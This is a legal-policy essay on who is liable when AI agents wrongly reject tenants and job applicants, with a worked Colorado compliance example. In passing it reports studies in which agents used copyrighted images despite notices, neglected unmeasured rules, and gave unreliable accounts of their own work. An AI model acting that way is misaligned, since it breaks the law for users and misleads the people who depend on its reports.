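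In a 2025 survey of 4,073 American adults, Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* found that only 8 percent thought current laws adequately protect them from AI in financial services. This measures trust, and most respondents presumably couldn't have said what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires.

### Coordination

Each private or state suit concerns one kind of refusal, so these suits don't solve the problem of the split record. Agencies could solve part of it by sharing what they find. Bank supervisors must already refer patterns of lending discrimination to the Justice Department. In April 2023 the CFPB, FTC, EEOC and Justice Department issued a joint statement that existing law applies to automated systems, but the statement created no joint examinations and no shared place to send questions.

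Britain has gone a little further, with its data protection, competition, communications and financial regulators working together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. From April 2024 the forum ran a one-year pilot in which a company whose product fell under several regulators could get one informal answer to a question from all four. In October 2025 it asked businesses where the rules on AI agents overlap or are unclear to them. The forum has no powers of its own, so each regulator still enforces only its own law.

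Its membership covers some agents better than others. An assistant that reads a renter's bank statements and compares loans would concern at least two of the four regulators, which could agree on what to tell its developer. An agent that turned down tenants and job applicants because of their race would mainly concern the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces a single Equality Act across employment, housing and lending but isn't a member.

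## Proposals for assigning responsibility for what agents do

Suppose a woman applies for an apartment and shares a name with a tenant whom another landlord evicted in 2023. The property manager's AI agent finds the eviction in court records, mistakenly adds it to her file and rejects her. She rents a similar apartment nearby for $150 a month more. Over a twelve-month lease, the mistake costs her $1,800, plus the $60 she paid to apply.

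Federal law offers her little help. The agent didn't treat her worse because of a protected trait, so she has no obvious claim under the Fair Housing Act. The Fair Credit Reporting Act probably doesn't apply either, because the manager compiled the file itself and for its own use. Courts also tend to reject negligence claims between strangers when the only loss is money. From January she could ask a Colorado manager to correct the file, but not to compensate her.

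Some legal scholars would make the AI itself a legal person that people could sue. Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, according to the abstract of her paper posted on Marginal Revolution (*Governing agentic AI*, 2026). She writes that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no identifiable human behind it. Most proposals therefore hold a person or company responsible, but they disagree about which one.

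### An objective standard for people who use AI

Many legal rules depend on what someone meant to do. The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin worry in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that such rules could excuse harm done through software, which has no intentions. They would hold the people and companies that design, maintain and use AI programs responsible under objective standards.

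Under this proposal, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, the people behind a program would be liable for failing to act reasonably. If the law already demands more than that, as it does of trustees, the higher standard would stay, so that nobody gets a lighter duty by replacing a human with an AI agent.

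Ayres and Balkin would treat software differently because, they argue, rules about intention mostly protect human freedom, which a program doesn't have. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors in a case about online threats to show that the defendant had some understanding of how threatening his words were, because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution.

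The rejected tenant's claim would depend on whether the manager took reasonable care. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would be expected to prevent. If the agent puts the wrong record in one file out of 200, and each mistake costs an applicant $1,860, the expected loss is $9.30 per application. If checking that the dates of birth match costs 50 cents, a manager who skips the check is careless under this test.

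But if the two women also shared a date of birth, and the manager had checked it, the tenant would probably get nothing. The proposal's defenders can reply that she would also get nothing if a careful clerk had made the mistake, and that they want agents and clerks treated equally. That reply is less satisfying when an agent handles far more applications than a clerk could, because a small error rate then affects many more people.

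The standard would also change as models improve. Ayres and Balkin discuss a similar example, a model that invents crimes when someone asks about a named person. They compare the model to a defectively designed product, and expect its designers to test it, filter its output and keep it up to date. They also expect users to verify what it writes, at least until invented facts become rare enough for people to rely on it. After that, a manager who doesn't check the file might no longer count as careless, and the tenant would have to bring any claim against the developer.

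Presuming that an AI agent acted intentionally would make the most difference in discrimination cases, since an agent can turn someone away because of race even if no human had a discriminatory motive. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay (2026), proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person.

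Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, disagrees that intention is missing and traces it through five layers: the goal the developer sets for training, the training itself, the deployer's settings, the user's prompt, and oversight after release. He would grade each party's responsibility by how specific its choice was and how foreseeable the result was. In one of his examples, someone chose past spending as a health care algorithm's measure of medical need, and as an unintended result, sicker Black patients got less help than white patients.

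Hilbert's layers are a good way to find the responsible people, but using them won't always prove intentional discrimination. Judge Lin held in the Workday case that knowing about a tool's unequal effects isn't intent, so choosing a poor measure seems even further from wanting to exclude Black patients.

### Product liability for developers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a law from 1985, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for some harms from a defective product even if it took every care. The same rule applies to a company that makes a defective component or substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control.

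The Directive also deals with products that change after sale. Blycha and colleagues point out that a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning. A developer that controls a product's updates can't escape liability by showing that the first version worked properly.

Its rules of evidence help people who can't inspect the software. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely.

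None of this would help the rejected tenant, even in Europe. The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. According to its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive to make other claims easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

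A legislature could add financial loss to the list. American product law would then help the tenant in one respect, because it generally lets an injured person sue any company in the chain of sale. As Wang and colleagues explain, the court leaves the companies to decide among themselves who ultimately pays.

She would still have to show a defect, which could be hard if a general-purpose agent does most tasks well but handles names badly. According to Hilbert, courts have mostly avoided this problem by judging one feature at a time, though the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) treated an entire chatbot as a product. A court that looked only at the agent's people search could ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. The developer would have trouble defending a search that matches people by name alone.

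Developers facing wider liability might refuse housing work, which would take a useful tool away from small landlords. They might also write longer instructions and blame landlords who ignore them. Supporters of wider liability can answer that there are few developers and that each can fix a fault for all its customers at once. That argument is strong if the fault is in the search feature, but weak if the manager wrote the bad criteria.

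### Rules for uses and for the whole chain

Wang and colleagues would start with how a technology is used and the consequences, and they warn against regulating a technique. Their example is EU law on genetically modified crops, which applied to a particular method of altering DNA. Seed producers therefore switched to chemicals and radiation, which change a plant's genes at random, and the new crops may be no safer. A housing law that applied only to very large AI models would similarly give a tenant-screening company a reason to switch to a small one.

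They accept rules based on technical features as a last resort, when rules about how the technology is used have proved impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits exceed its costs. A rule requiring image generators to have filters that block fake sexual images of real people might qualify, because the harm is immediate and easy to cause. A similar rule for tenant-screening software doesn't seem to qualify, because a rule about rejecting tenants works whatever software the manager uses.

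Their third recommendation is to examine the whole chain of steps that leads to a harm, including the practical obstacles that existing law relies on. They give the example of biological weapons, which require knowledge, materials and a laboratory. Current rules work partly because materials and laboratories are hard to get. If AI makes the knowledge easy to get, controls on that knowledge may fail, although controls on materials would still work.

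The same method can be applied to the rejected tenant. Congress placed the accuracy duties of the Fair Credit Reporting Act on reporting agencies in 1970, when compiling files on hundreds of strangers required a specialised business. The Act's protection implicitly depended on that expense. An agent can now compile the same files in an afternoon for a property manager, who has none of an agency's duties. Congress could restore the protection by requiring anyone who searches outside sources when judging an applicant to show the applicant the file and correct any errors.

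The manager would then have the main duty, and others along the chain would have lighter ones. For example, a court that publishes eviction records could include enough detail to tell two people apart, though some courts leave out birth dates to protect privacy.

Critics could say that this puts many duties on small businesses that don't understand their software, and lets each party blame the next. Wang and colleagues concede that statutes built around roles become outdated quickly as the roles change, but they think divided roles are manageable as long as somebody is ultimately liable. Their proposal is least specific about how to divide a tenant's loss between a manager and a developer who are both partly at fault.

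### Agents that refuse to break the law

All three approaches rely on people having reasons to make their agents behave. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building obedience to law into the agent. The agent would be loyal to the person it works for but refuse to do anything illegal for them. The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties on the agent itself, without giving it rights or personhood. They compare the agent to a knife that could sense an imminent murder and retract its blade. Requiring the knife to do so would seem reasonable and wouldn't excuse the murderer. In practice, people and companies would bear the consequences. They give sample rules for everyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent. For instance, a developer might have to take reasonable care to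 make its agents follow the law, while a deployer might be strictly liable if its agents don't.

Another objection is that most serious offences require a state of mind, which software may lack. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts already infer human intentions from outward evidence, and could do the same for AI agents. Courts could treat an agent as knowing whatever is in its input, and could also use its instructions, training and written reasoning as evidence. The written reasoning is the weakest of these, because in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment it didn't reveal the bias that affected the results.

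They don't think lawsuits after the event are enough, because violations can be hard to detect, causes are hard to prove, and some defendants can't pay. They would therefore require some agents to pass a test of whether they follow the law before deployment. Their case is strongest for agents used in government, where officials' legal immunities make lawsuits a weak threat. They are more cautious about private business, where approval rules could slow innovation and restrict personal liberty.

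Researchers can measure how well agents follow the law without such training. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested 11 models on choosing pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half of the 200 pictures were in the public domain and half were under copyright. The researchers matched the two groups for quality, so the reliable clue was a copyright notice in each file's metadata. Every task could be done legally.

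With no mention of copyright, the models chose a copyrighted picture in 38 to 50 percent of runs, depending on the model and the task. People with no legal training did so about 36 percent of the time. An instruction to respect copyright cut the rate to between 10 and 25 percent for the models and about 2 percent for the people. When the user said not to worry about licences, the commercial models complied with copyright more often than they did with no instruction. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, complied less often, and one chose copyrighted pictures in two-thirds of runs.

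Hui and colleagues read 100 violations from three of the models and found that in about 45 the agent had never opened the copyright data. In roughly 25 others, it had opened the data and used the picture anyway, sometimes reasoning that the user must already have permission. An agent would fail in much the same way in a case like the rejected tenant's if it skipped a birth date or assumed that the manager had checked it.

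These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also notes that simple instructions can improve compliance. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on progress alone: developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and agents trained this way learn to neglect rules that nobody measures. It proposes a test in which finishing the task conflicts with the rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests requiring developers to run such tests periodically and publish details of their models' instructions.

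Even an agent that always follows the law might reject the tenant, because a manager who makes an honest mistake about an eviction may not be breaking any law. An agent also can't detect some violations from a single application. It can refuse to reject a mother for having children, but it needs data on other applicants to detect disparate impact. O'Keefe and colleagues expect capable agents to research the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. The proposal seems most useful for clear rules, such as a requirement to send a notice before a rejection.

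### Identifiers, logs and a registry

Tenants can't complain about a company they can't identify. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no technical standard covers the whole process of people delegating authority to agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose systems outside the agent that would fill some of these gaps. The most important would link an agent's actions to a person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when someone has a legal claim. Each running copy of an agent would also have its own identifier, so an investigator could connect a leasing chatbot with the smaller agents it created to search for records. Certificates could state which tools an agent may use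 and how closely people supervise it.

Blycha and colleagues propose an Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026. An independent registry would record every agent and tie it to at least one legal person. Each agent would carry software versions of the relevant contracts and laws, and a control system would check each act against them before it happened. Withdrawing the agent's authority would stop it. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should deal only with registered agents, so refusing to register would mean losing business.

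In the eviction case, the registry would be of little use to the tenant, because she already knows which manager rejected her. She needs to know where the record came from, and only a good log would show that. The log can't depend on the agent's own account of its work, because Shapira and colleagues found such accounts unreliable. Identification would help more if she had dealt with an anonymous leasing assistant on a listings site, or if a swindler had posed as the landlord.

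Chan and colleagues warn that collecting identities for agent identifiers reduces anonymity, which can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. They also warn that thieves could steal an agent's identifier. A prototype called *Binding Agent ID* (2025) makes theft harder by checking the operator's biometric data and cryptographically proving that the agent is running the correct code, but the biometric check adds very sensitive data to the system.

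Certificates can also mislead. TRUSTe, now TrustArc, often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them, and one study that Chan and colleagues cite found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without. A rental agent's certificate might reassure applicants without making their files more accurate. Still, a registry would make every other proposal easier to enforce, though it wouldn't decide who should pay.

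### A duty of loyalty for consumer assistants

A human broker who finds homes for a client usually owes that client loyalty under agency law. Software can't owe this duty, so some scholars would place it on the company that offers the assistant. In 2016 Balkin proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries", with special obligations to the people whose data they collect and use. He and Ayres add that a company using AI for a fiduciary's work must give clients the highest standard of care.

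Consumer Reports explains why consumers might need such protection. Cloud companies earn money from the computing that AI uses, whether or not the AI helps anyone. If developers reward a system for keeping people's attention, it may flatter its users, and if they reward it for revenue, it may set prices that nobody can explain. In the organisation's 2025 survey, 75 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI in financial services could cause bias or unfair treatment.

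Under a duty of loyalty, a renter's assistant could not rank a building higher because its owner paid a commission, unless the higher ranking also served the renter. Mortgage originators already follow a limited version of this rule. A loyal assistant might also have checked what records appear under the tenant's name before she applied, and warned her about the other woman's eviction.

The manager's agent, however, would owe its loyalty to the manager. Even if both agents were loyal and dealt with each other perfectly, the tenant could end up with a false record. Balkin's version might protect her because the company behind the manager's agent would also be using her data, but that company would then owe loyalty to both sides of the same decision.

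Lina Khan and David Pozen, also law professors, objected in 2019 that directors of these companies already owe duties to shareholders, who profit when users spend more time and see more advertising. They argued that a company can't be fully loyal to both users and shareholders. Balkin answers that a duty to shareholders never permits a company to break its legal duties to others. He is right about the law, but the duty to users would be hard to enforce if the assistant's only income came from landlords. A ban on particular payments might be easier to enforce than a general duty.

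### Insurance and compensation funds

Liability is of little use if the defendant has no money. A legislature could require anyone who deploys an agent to carry insurance, as most states require of drivers. Blycha and colleagues argue that companies will avoid agents if they face strict liability without a practical way to insure against it.

Insurers could also encourage care. If a manager receives 1,000 applications a year and one in 200 applicants is matched with someone else's record, five people lose $1,860 each, or $9,300 in total. If checking birth dates cuts the rate to one in 2,000, the expected loss falls to $930. The check costs $500 a year and reduces expected losses by $8,370, so an insurer would have good reason to require it.

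Insurance works only if people make claims. If one victim in twenty discovers the mistake, a check that costs $500 saves the insurer only about $420, so the insurer has no reason to require it. Insurance therefore depends on the notices and files that would let tenants discover mistakes.

*Liability Vacuum*, an undated essay, argues that insurers find AI failures as hard to foresee as courts do, so premiums may be arbitrary, or exclusions so broad that the policy is useless. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Chan and colleagues suggest that records of how often human overseers reject an agent's actions could help insurers estimate its reliability.

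A compensation fund would pay the tenant regardless of who was at fault. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. Hilbert names vaccine regulation among his models for reform. A levy of $9.30 per rental application would cover the mistakes in the example if every victim filed a claim.

The weakness of a flat levy is that it charges a careful manager as much as a careless one, so the birth date check would cost the manager $500 and save nothing. A fund could charge more to companies with bad records, or pay the victims and then sue whoever was careless. Either change would bring back some of the investigation that a fund is meant to avoid.

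### One statute or several amendments

Legislators who adopted any of these proposals would also have to decide whether to write one statute for agents in every sector or amend the housing, credit, employment and reporting laws separately.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how British governments from 2018 onwards preferred to regulate AI where people use it, through existing regulators. In its 2021 national strategy, the government acknowledged the drawbacks of this approach, including contradictory rules in different sectors and overlapping responsibilities that burden companies. In a 2022 policy paper, it tried to reduce these problems by giving all the regulators common principles, while asking them to prefer guidance to new rules.

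Ritchie and colleagues propose a new regulator for the development of the most advanced AI in Britain and separate updates to the law on discrimination and on AI agents, rather than replacing this arrangement with one AI law. This suits general-purpose AI fairly well, because one regulator would supervise risks that come from the model itself, while the wrongful rejection of a housing applicant would remain a housing matter.

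A single American statute would be simpler for the tenant. She would have the same right to an explanation and a correction whether the agent rejected her for an apartment or a job, and the manager would need only one procedure. Colorado's new act works this way. But a single statute would have to suit small landlords, national banks and hospitals, so it might end up requiring only what all of them can manage. The statute's definition of an agent could also become outdated.

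Separate amendments would keep each sector's enforcers and remedies, but Congress would have to pass several of them, and the gaps between the statutes would remain. For factual mistakes, one amendment may be enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already covers information used for decisions about credit, jobs and housing, so extending it to files that a business compiles for itself would reach all three. This wouldn't address discrimination, for which each statute has different tests.

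### Where the proposals conflict

Most of these proposals are compatible. A registry doesn't rule out insurance, and an agent that follows the law can still have a defective search feature. The proposals conflict mainly when only one party can pay for the tenant's loss.

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should often fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For the mistaken eviction, this is probably the developer. If the developer could make its people search require a second identifier for $50,000, and 10,000 managers would otherwise each spend $100 finding out that they need one, fixing the product would save $950,000. But no developer can decide for a manager whether a five-year-old eviction should count. Product liability suits errors in the search, and an objective standard for users suits the manager's decision. Responsibility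 will be hard to divide in a case that involves both.

The evidence is also split among the parties. The manager has the application, the prompt and perhaps the log. The developer knows which version of the model was running and how it performed in tests, but may already have deleted the manager's data. The tenant knows that the eviction isn't hers. Under an objective standard, she usually has to prove carelessness with documents she doesn't have, while the European directive can shift that burden to the manufacturer. That shift is fair to a company that kept poor records, but harder on a developer that deleted them to protect applicants' privacy or never had them because the manager ran the model on its own computers.

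The company most able to pay may have had little to do with the mistake. Suppose a court finds the manager 80 percent at fault and the developer 20 percent, and the manager is bankrupt. Under a relative-fault rule like Colorado's, the tenant might collect only the developer's share, $372 of her $1,860. Under the product liability approach, she could collect the full amount from the developer, which would then bear the loss from the manager's carelessness and probably raise its prices for careful customers too. Insurance could cover the manager's share, but only if the manager had bought it.

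Few lawyers would take a case worth $1,860 under any of these rules. If a legislature wants people like her to recover their money, a cheap claims procedure may help more than choosing the best defendant.

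## A worked example: one agent and 320 people

The mistaken eviction harmed one tenant, but the property manager's agent processed applications from 320 people in a week. Suppose the manager is a Denver company with thirty employees, and the agent finished its work on Friday 15 January 2027. It rejected 150 of 200 rental applicants and left 84 of 120 job applicants off the shortlist, and nobody at the company read the applications. It also sent a lender the names, phone numbers and deposit amounts of the 50 accepted tenants. The lender pays the manager for each introduction and charges the tenants interest over twelve months. The tenants completed the lender's form on 19 January, and the lender declined 10 of them.

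| Act | Statute (section) | Responsible party | Duty | Deadline | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the agent on 320 applicants | Colorado ADMT Act (Laws that cover several sectors at once) | Manager | Post a public notice | Before the agent starts | Attorney general |
| Reject 150 tenants | Colorado ADMT Act | Manager | Explain the decision and the agent's role | 14 February | Attorney general |
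| Reject 150 tenants | Colorado's rental application law | Manager | Give written reasons | 4 February | Tenants |
| Reject 150 tenants | Fair Housing Act (Housing) | Manager and the building's owner | Don't discriminate | Tenants can sue until January 2029 | HUD, Justice Department, tenants |
| Leave out 84 job applicants | Colorado ADMT Act | Manager | Explain the decision and the agent's role | 14 February | Attorney general |
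| Leave out 84 job applicants | Title VII (Employment) | Manager; perhaps the agent's supplier (open) | Don't discriminate | Applicants can file a charge until 11 November | EEOC, applicants |
| Refer 50 tenants | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Lending) | Manager, as a referrer (open) | Don't discriminate or discourage | None | CFPB, FTC, tenants |
| Decline 10 loans | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Lending) | Lender | Send a refusal notice | 18 February | CFPB, FTC, borrowers |
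| Compile 320 files | Fair Credit Reporting Act (Credit reporting) | Nobody if the manager used the software for itself; the supplier if it sold the files (open) | Accuracy, access and disputes | Usually 30 days for a dispute | FTC, CFPB, people in the files |

"Open" means that no court has settled the answer. The answers under Colorado's ADMT Act are also untested, because the Act will be only two weeks old. They are based on its text and the attorney general's rules.

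### The gap in the shortlist

Among the 120 job applicants, the agent shortlisted 24 of the 60 men (40 percent) and 12 of the 60 women (20 percent), so the women's rate was half the men's.

That is well below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies adopted this rule of thumb in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. With 24 men on the shortlist, the manager would have needed at least 20 women to pass.

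The rule helps agencies choose which employers to look at. Failing it doesn't prove discrimination, and a court can rely on other evidence. The ratio doesn't account for how many people applied. A shortlist of 22 men and 14 women would still fail, at 0.64, although chance could easily produce that gap. An employer that interviewed 900 of 3,000 men and 780 of 3,000 women would pass, at 0.87, with a gap that would almost never occur by chance.

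A significance test measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as uneven as the one observed. If 36 of the 120 names were drawn from a hat, an average of 18 would be women. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number typically varies from draw to draw, is about 2.5. The agent's 12 women are 6 below the average, or 2.4 standard deviations. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 12, in either direction, would come up in about 2.8 percent of draws.

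The gap exceeds the two standard deviations that courts often look for, so the manager needs to explain it. But the evidence is weaker than the 0.5 ratio makes it look, because the gap would have been 1.6 standard deviations if the agent had replaced just two of the men with women.

Neither calculation shows why the gap arose. Suppose the vacancies are for air-conditioning technicians, who need a federal certificate to handle refrigerants. If 30 of the men and 15 of the women hold one, and the agent shortlisted only certificate holders, it shortlisted 80 percent of the qualified applicants of each sex. The manager could justify the whole gap, because the law requires the certificate for the work. The manager would have much more trouble justifying a gap that arose because the agent marked people down for time away from work.

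An applicant normally has to identify the particular practice that caused the gap, which is hard when a language model reads each application as a whole. But Title VII lets her challenge the whole process as a single practice if she can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. A manager that can't say how its agent weighed the applications would have trouble arguing that they can be.

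The EEOC may withdraw its support for the four-fifths rule in the same month as the example. According to National Law Review, the EEOC projected in its agenda that a final rule rescinding its part of the guidelines would come in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The rescission wouldn't affect how other agencies use the guidelines, according to the agenda entry.

*The Big Ten*, a guide to the agenda from the employment law firm Constangy, lists a separate proposal to drop the guidelines' record-keeping requirements. That change could matter more to the women in this case, because the arithmetic works under Title VII with or without a federal rule of thumb, but it requires knowing how many women applied.

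### The 234 notices

The manager owes a Colorado notice to 234 people: 150 rejected tenants and 84 rejected job applicants. The notices are due by 14 February, 30 days after 15 January. Nobody reviewed the agent's choices, so the manager can't argue that the agent's output played only a small part in the decisions. The manager can't claim an exemption as a small company either, because Colorado's Act has no size threshold.

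The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), includes an example much like the manager's shortlist. An employer's software uses a consumer report to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interviews, and the employer sends notices to the other 77. The employer's notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act can also serve as the Colorado notices if they explain the Colorado rights. The draft also called for companies to use two channels, such as email and post, where they had them, so the manager would have 468 messages to send.

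Notices to the rental applicants are due earlier. Under a 2019 Colorado law, a landlord that rejects a rental application must give written reasons and make a good-faith effort to do so within 20 days, which here means by 4 February. One letter sent by then can satisfy both laws.

The web files make these letters harder to write. Under the August draft, an applicant who asked for more information was entitled to the name of each source, including any website, court or data broker. The October draft kept that requirement and presumed that a company knows where its vendor's information came from. Crenshaw objected that tracing every source may be impossible for companies that handle many applications, and asked for categories such as "public records" instead. That objection is reasonable for a long chain of data brokers but less reasonable here, because an agent can record each page it opens.

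The draft also favored applicants in disputes. If the manager got a fact from a source other than the applicant and had no documents to support it, the applicant's word was enough to establish that it was wrong. An applicant with an invented eviction in her file would only have to deny it.

If a tenth of the 234 people ask for human review, someone has to reconsider 23 decisions. The August draft required, where feasible, a reviewer who hadn't made the original decision and didn't report to whoever had. To refuse a review as commercially unreasonable, the manager also had to prove that it was.

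The draft presumed that a review was reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as when a property manager declined to renew a tenant's lease. An applicant who was turned down for one apartment and can rent another has a weaker claim to that presumption. The draft put the original decision on hold during a review "where possible", but by then the manager in this example will probably have signed leases with the 50 people it accepted.

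### The maximum penalty

The penalty section of Colorado's Consumer Protection Act, reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, applies the $20,000 maximum separately to each consumer involved. If the manager sent none of the 234 notices, the total penalty could reach 234 × $20,000, or $4.68 million.

The maximum rises to $50,000 when the victim is elderly, which in Colorado means 60 or over. If 20 of the 234 were that old, the total maximum would be $5.28 million. If the manager also never posted the public notice, the state could argue for another 320 violations, with penalties of up to $6.4 million. The penalties go to the state's general fund, not to the rejected applicants.

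The manager would probably pay little or nothing unless it had knowingly ignored its duties. If it received a notice of violation on 1 March, sending all 234 letters by 30 April would fall within the 60-day cure period.

xAI's lawsuit, which has put enforcement on hold, adds another uncertainty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the case could delay the Act's start, and decisions made on 15 January might then fall outside it altogether.

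### The 50 referrals and 10 refusals

Fifty introductions in a week, each for a fee, look regular enough to make the manager a referrer under Regulation B, though the fee doesn't make it a lender. A referrer must not discriminate against applicants or discourage them from applying.

The manager seems to have met both duties, because its agent referred every accepted tenant to the same lender. It is unsettled whether the manager owed these tenants any duty yet, because the CFPB's 2026 commentary generally protects only people who have requested or received credit. The agent sent the lender all 50 names without asking who wanted a loan.

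The lender must send the 10 refusal notices by 18 February, because its 30 days run from the completed applications, not from the referral. If software influenced the refusals, the lender also owes a Colorado notice, but one letter can satisfy both laws. The manager owes these 10 people no notice because it accepted them as tenants.

If the agent had also sent the lender its web files, the manager might be a consumer reporting agency for those 50 people, though no court has decided this for a business in its position. A wilful breach affecting all 50 would cost between $5,000 and $50,000, at $100 to $1,000 per person. Even if the manager wasn't an agency, a borrower refused because of a file would have 60 days to ask the lender what kind of information it had relied on.

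### The 320 files, calculated twice

If the manager used the software only to compile files for its own decisions, there is no consumer reporting agency, so damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act are zero, even for an applicant whose file contains an invented conviction.

Now suppose the supplier ran the searches and sold the manager 320 finished files at $5 each, earning $1,600. If the supplier is a consumer reporting agency and wilfully broke the Act for all 320 people, it owes $100 to $1,000 per person, or $32,000 to $320,000 in total. That is 20 to 200 times its revenue from the files, before any punitive damages and legal fees.

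Those totals apply only to a breach that affected all 320 people, such as never asking the manager why it wanted the files. A claim about accuracy would cover only the people whose files contain an error. At the error rate in the earlier example (one fact in 200, with 20 facts in each file), that would be about 30 people, and their damages would total between $3,000 and $30,000.

Buying the files would also give the manager duties of its own. As an employer, it would need written permission from the 120 job applicants before ordering reports on them. If it wilfully failed to get that permission, it could owe between $12,000 and $120,000, regardless of what the supplier owed.

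Whether the breach was wilful could matter more than the number of people. This is because a supplier that had reasonably misread the Act would owe at most actual losses, and most of the 320 could not prove any. The supplier's status is also unsettled while the Eightfold case is undecided.

### Three changes to the facts

| Answer | The supplier's terms forbade these uses | A person reviewed every rejection | The agent worked for the applicants |
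|---|---|---|---|
| 234 Colorado notices | Still due from the manager | Not due if the manager proves independent review (open) | Not due if the manager's staff decided without software |
| Title VII claim over the shortlist | Manager still liable; harder to sue the supplier (open) | Little change | Depends on who left the women out (open) |
| Referral duties | No change | No change | May fall on the assistant's company (open) |
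| Lender's 10 notices | No change | No change | No change |
| $32,000 to $320,000 for the files | Probably nothing, if the supplier enforced its terms | No change | Probably nothing (open) |

A ban in the supplier's terms mostly protects the supplier, and would protect it very little if it sold the manager files labelled "tenant report". The manager would still owe all 234 notices. If the manager had promised to reimburse the supplier, it might also have to pay the supplier's share of a discrimination award, because Colorado's bar on such promises has an exception for uses the developer never intended.

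Human review could remove the need for the 234 notices, but only if it was a real review. Thirty seconds on each application would take about two hours in total, while ten minutes each would take 39 hours, or a full working week. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* noted that under the August draft, a recruiter who looked at a ranked list and hired from the top of it would trigger the presumption that the software had influenced the decision. The presumption in the adopted rules is at least as easy to trigger. To rebut it, the manager would want records of what the reviewer read, how long the review took and which of the agent's choices the reviewer changed. Records showing that the reviewer agreed with the agent on all 234 applications would be poor evidence of independence.

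Human review wouldn't settle the Title VII claim, because a person can approve an unjustified practice. But if the reviewer found 8 more women who met the criteria, 20 of the 60 women would be on the shortlist and the ratio would rise to 0.83. The reviewer would have to apply the same criteria to the rejected men. Adding 8 women just to pass the four-fifths rule would be disparate treatment of the men.

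The legal position would change most if the applicants were using the agent themselves. If all 320 used the same company's assistant to look for homes and jobs, and the manager's staff read what they received and decided without software, the manager would owe no Colorado notices. It would still owe the 150 rejected tenants written reasons under the rental application law. If the assistant introduced tenants to the lender for a fee, its company would probably be the referrer. If it sent files to the manager on its users' instructions, the company could argue that each user was supplying their own information.

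The shortlist gap could reappear in whom the assistant tells about the jobs. Suppose it told 24 of the 60 men about the manager's vacancies, but only 12 of the 60 women. The ratio is still 0.5 and the gap is still 2.4 standard deviations, but the manager never saw the other 84 people. The women's best claim would be that the assistant's company is an employment agency under Title VII. Colorado's Act excludes search and recommendations, so the 84 would receive no notice and might never learn that the jobs existed.
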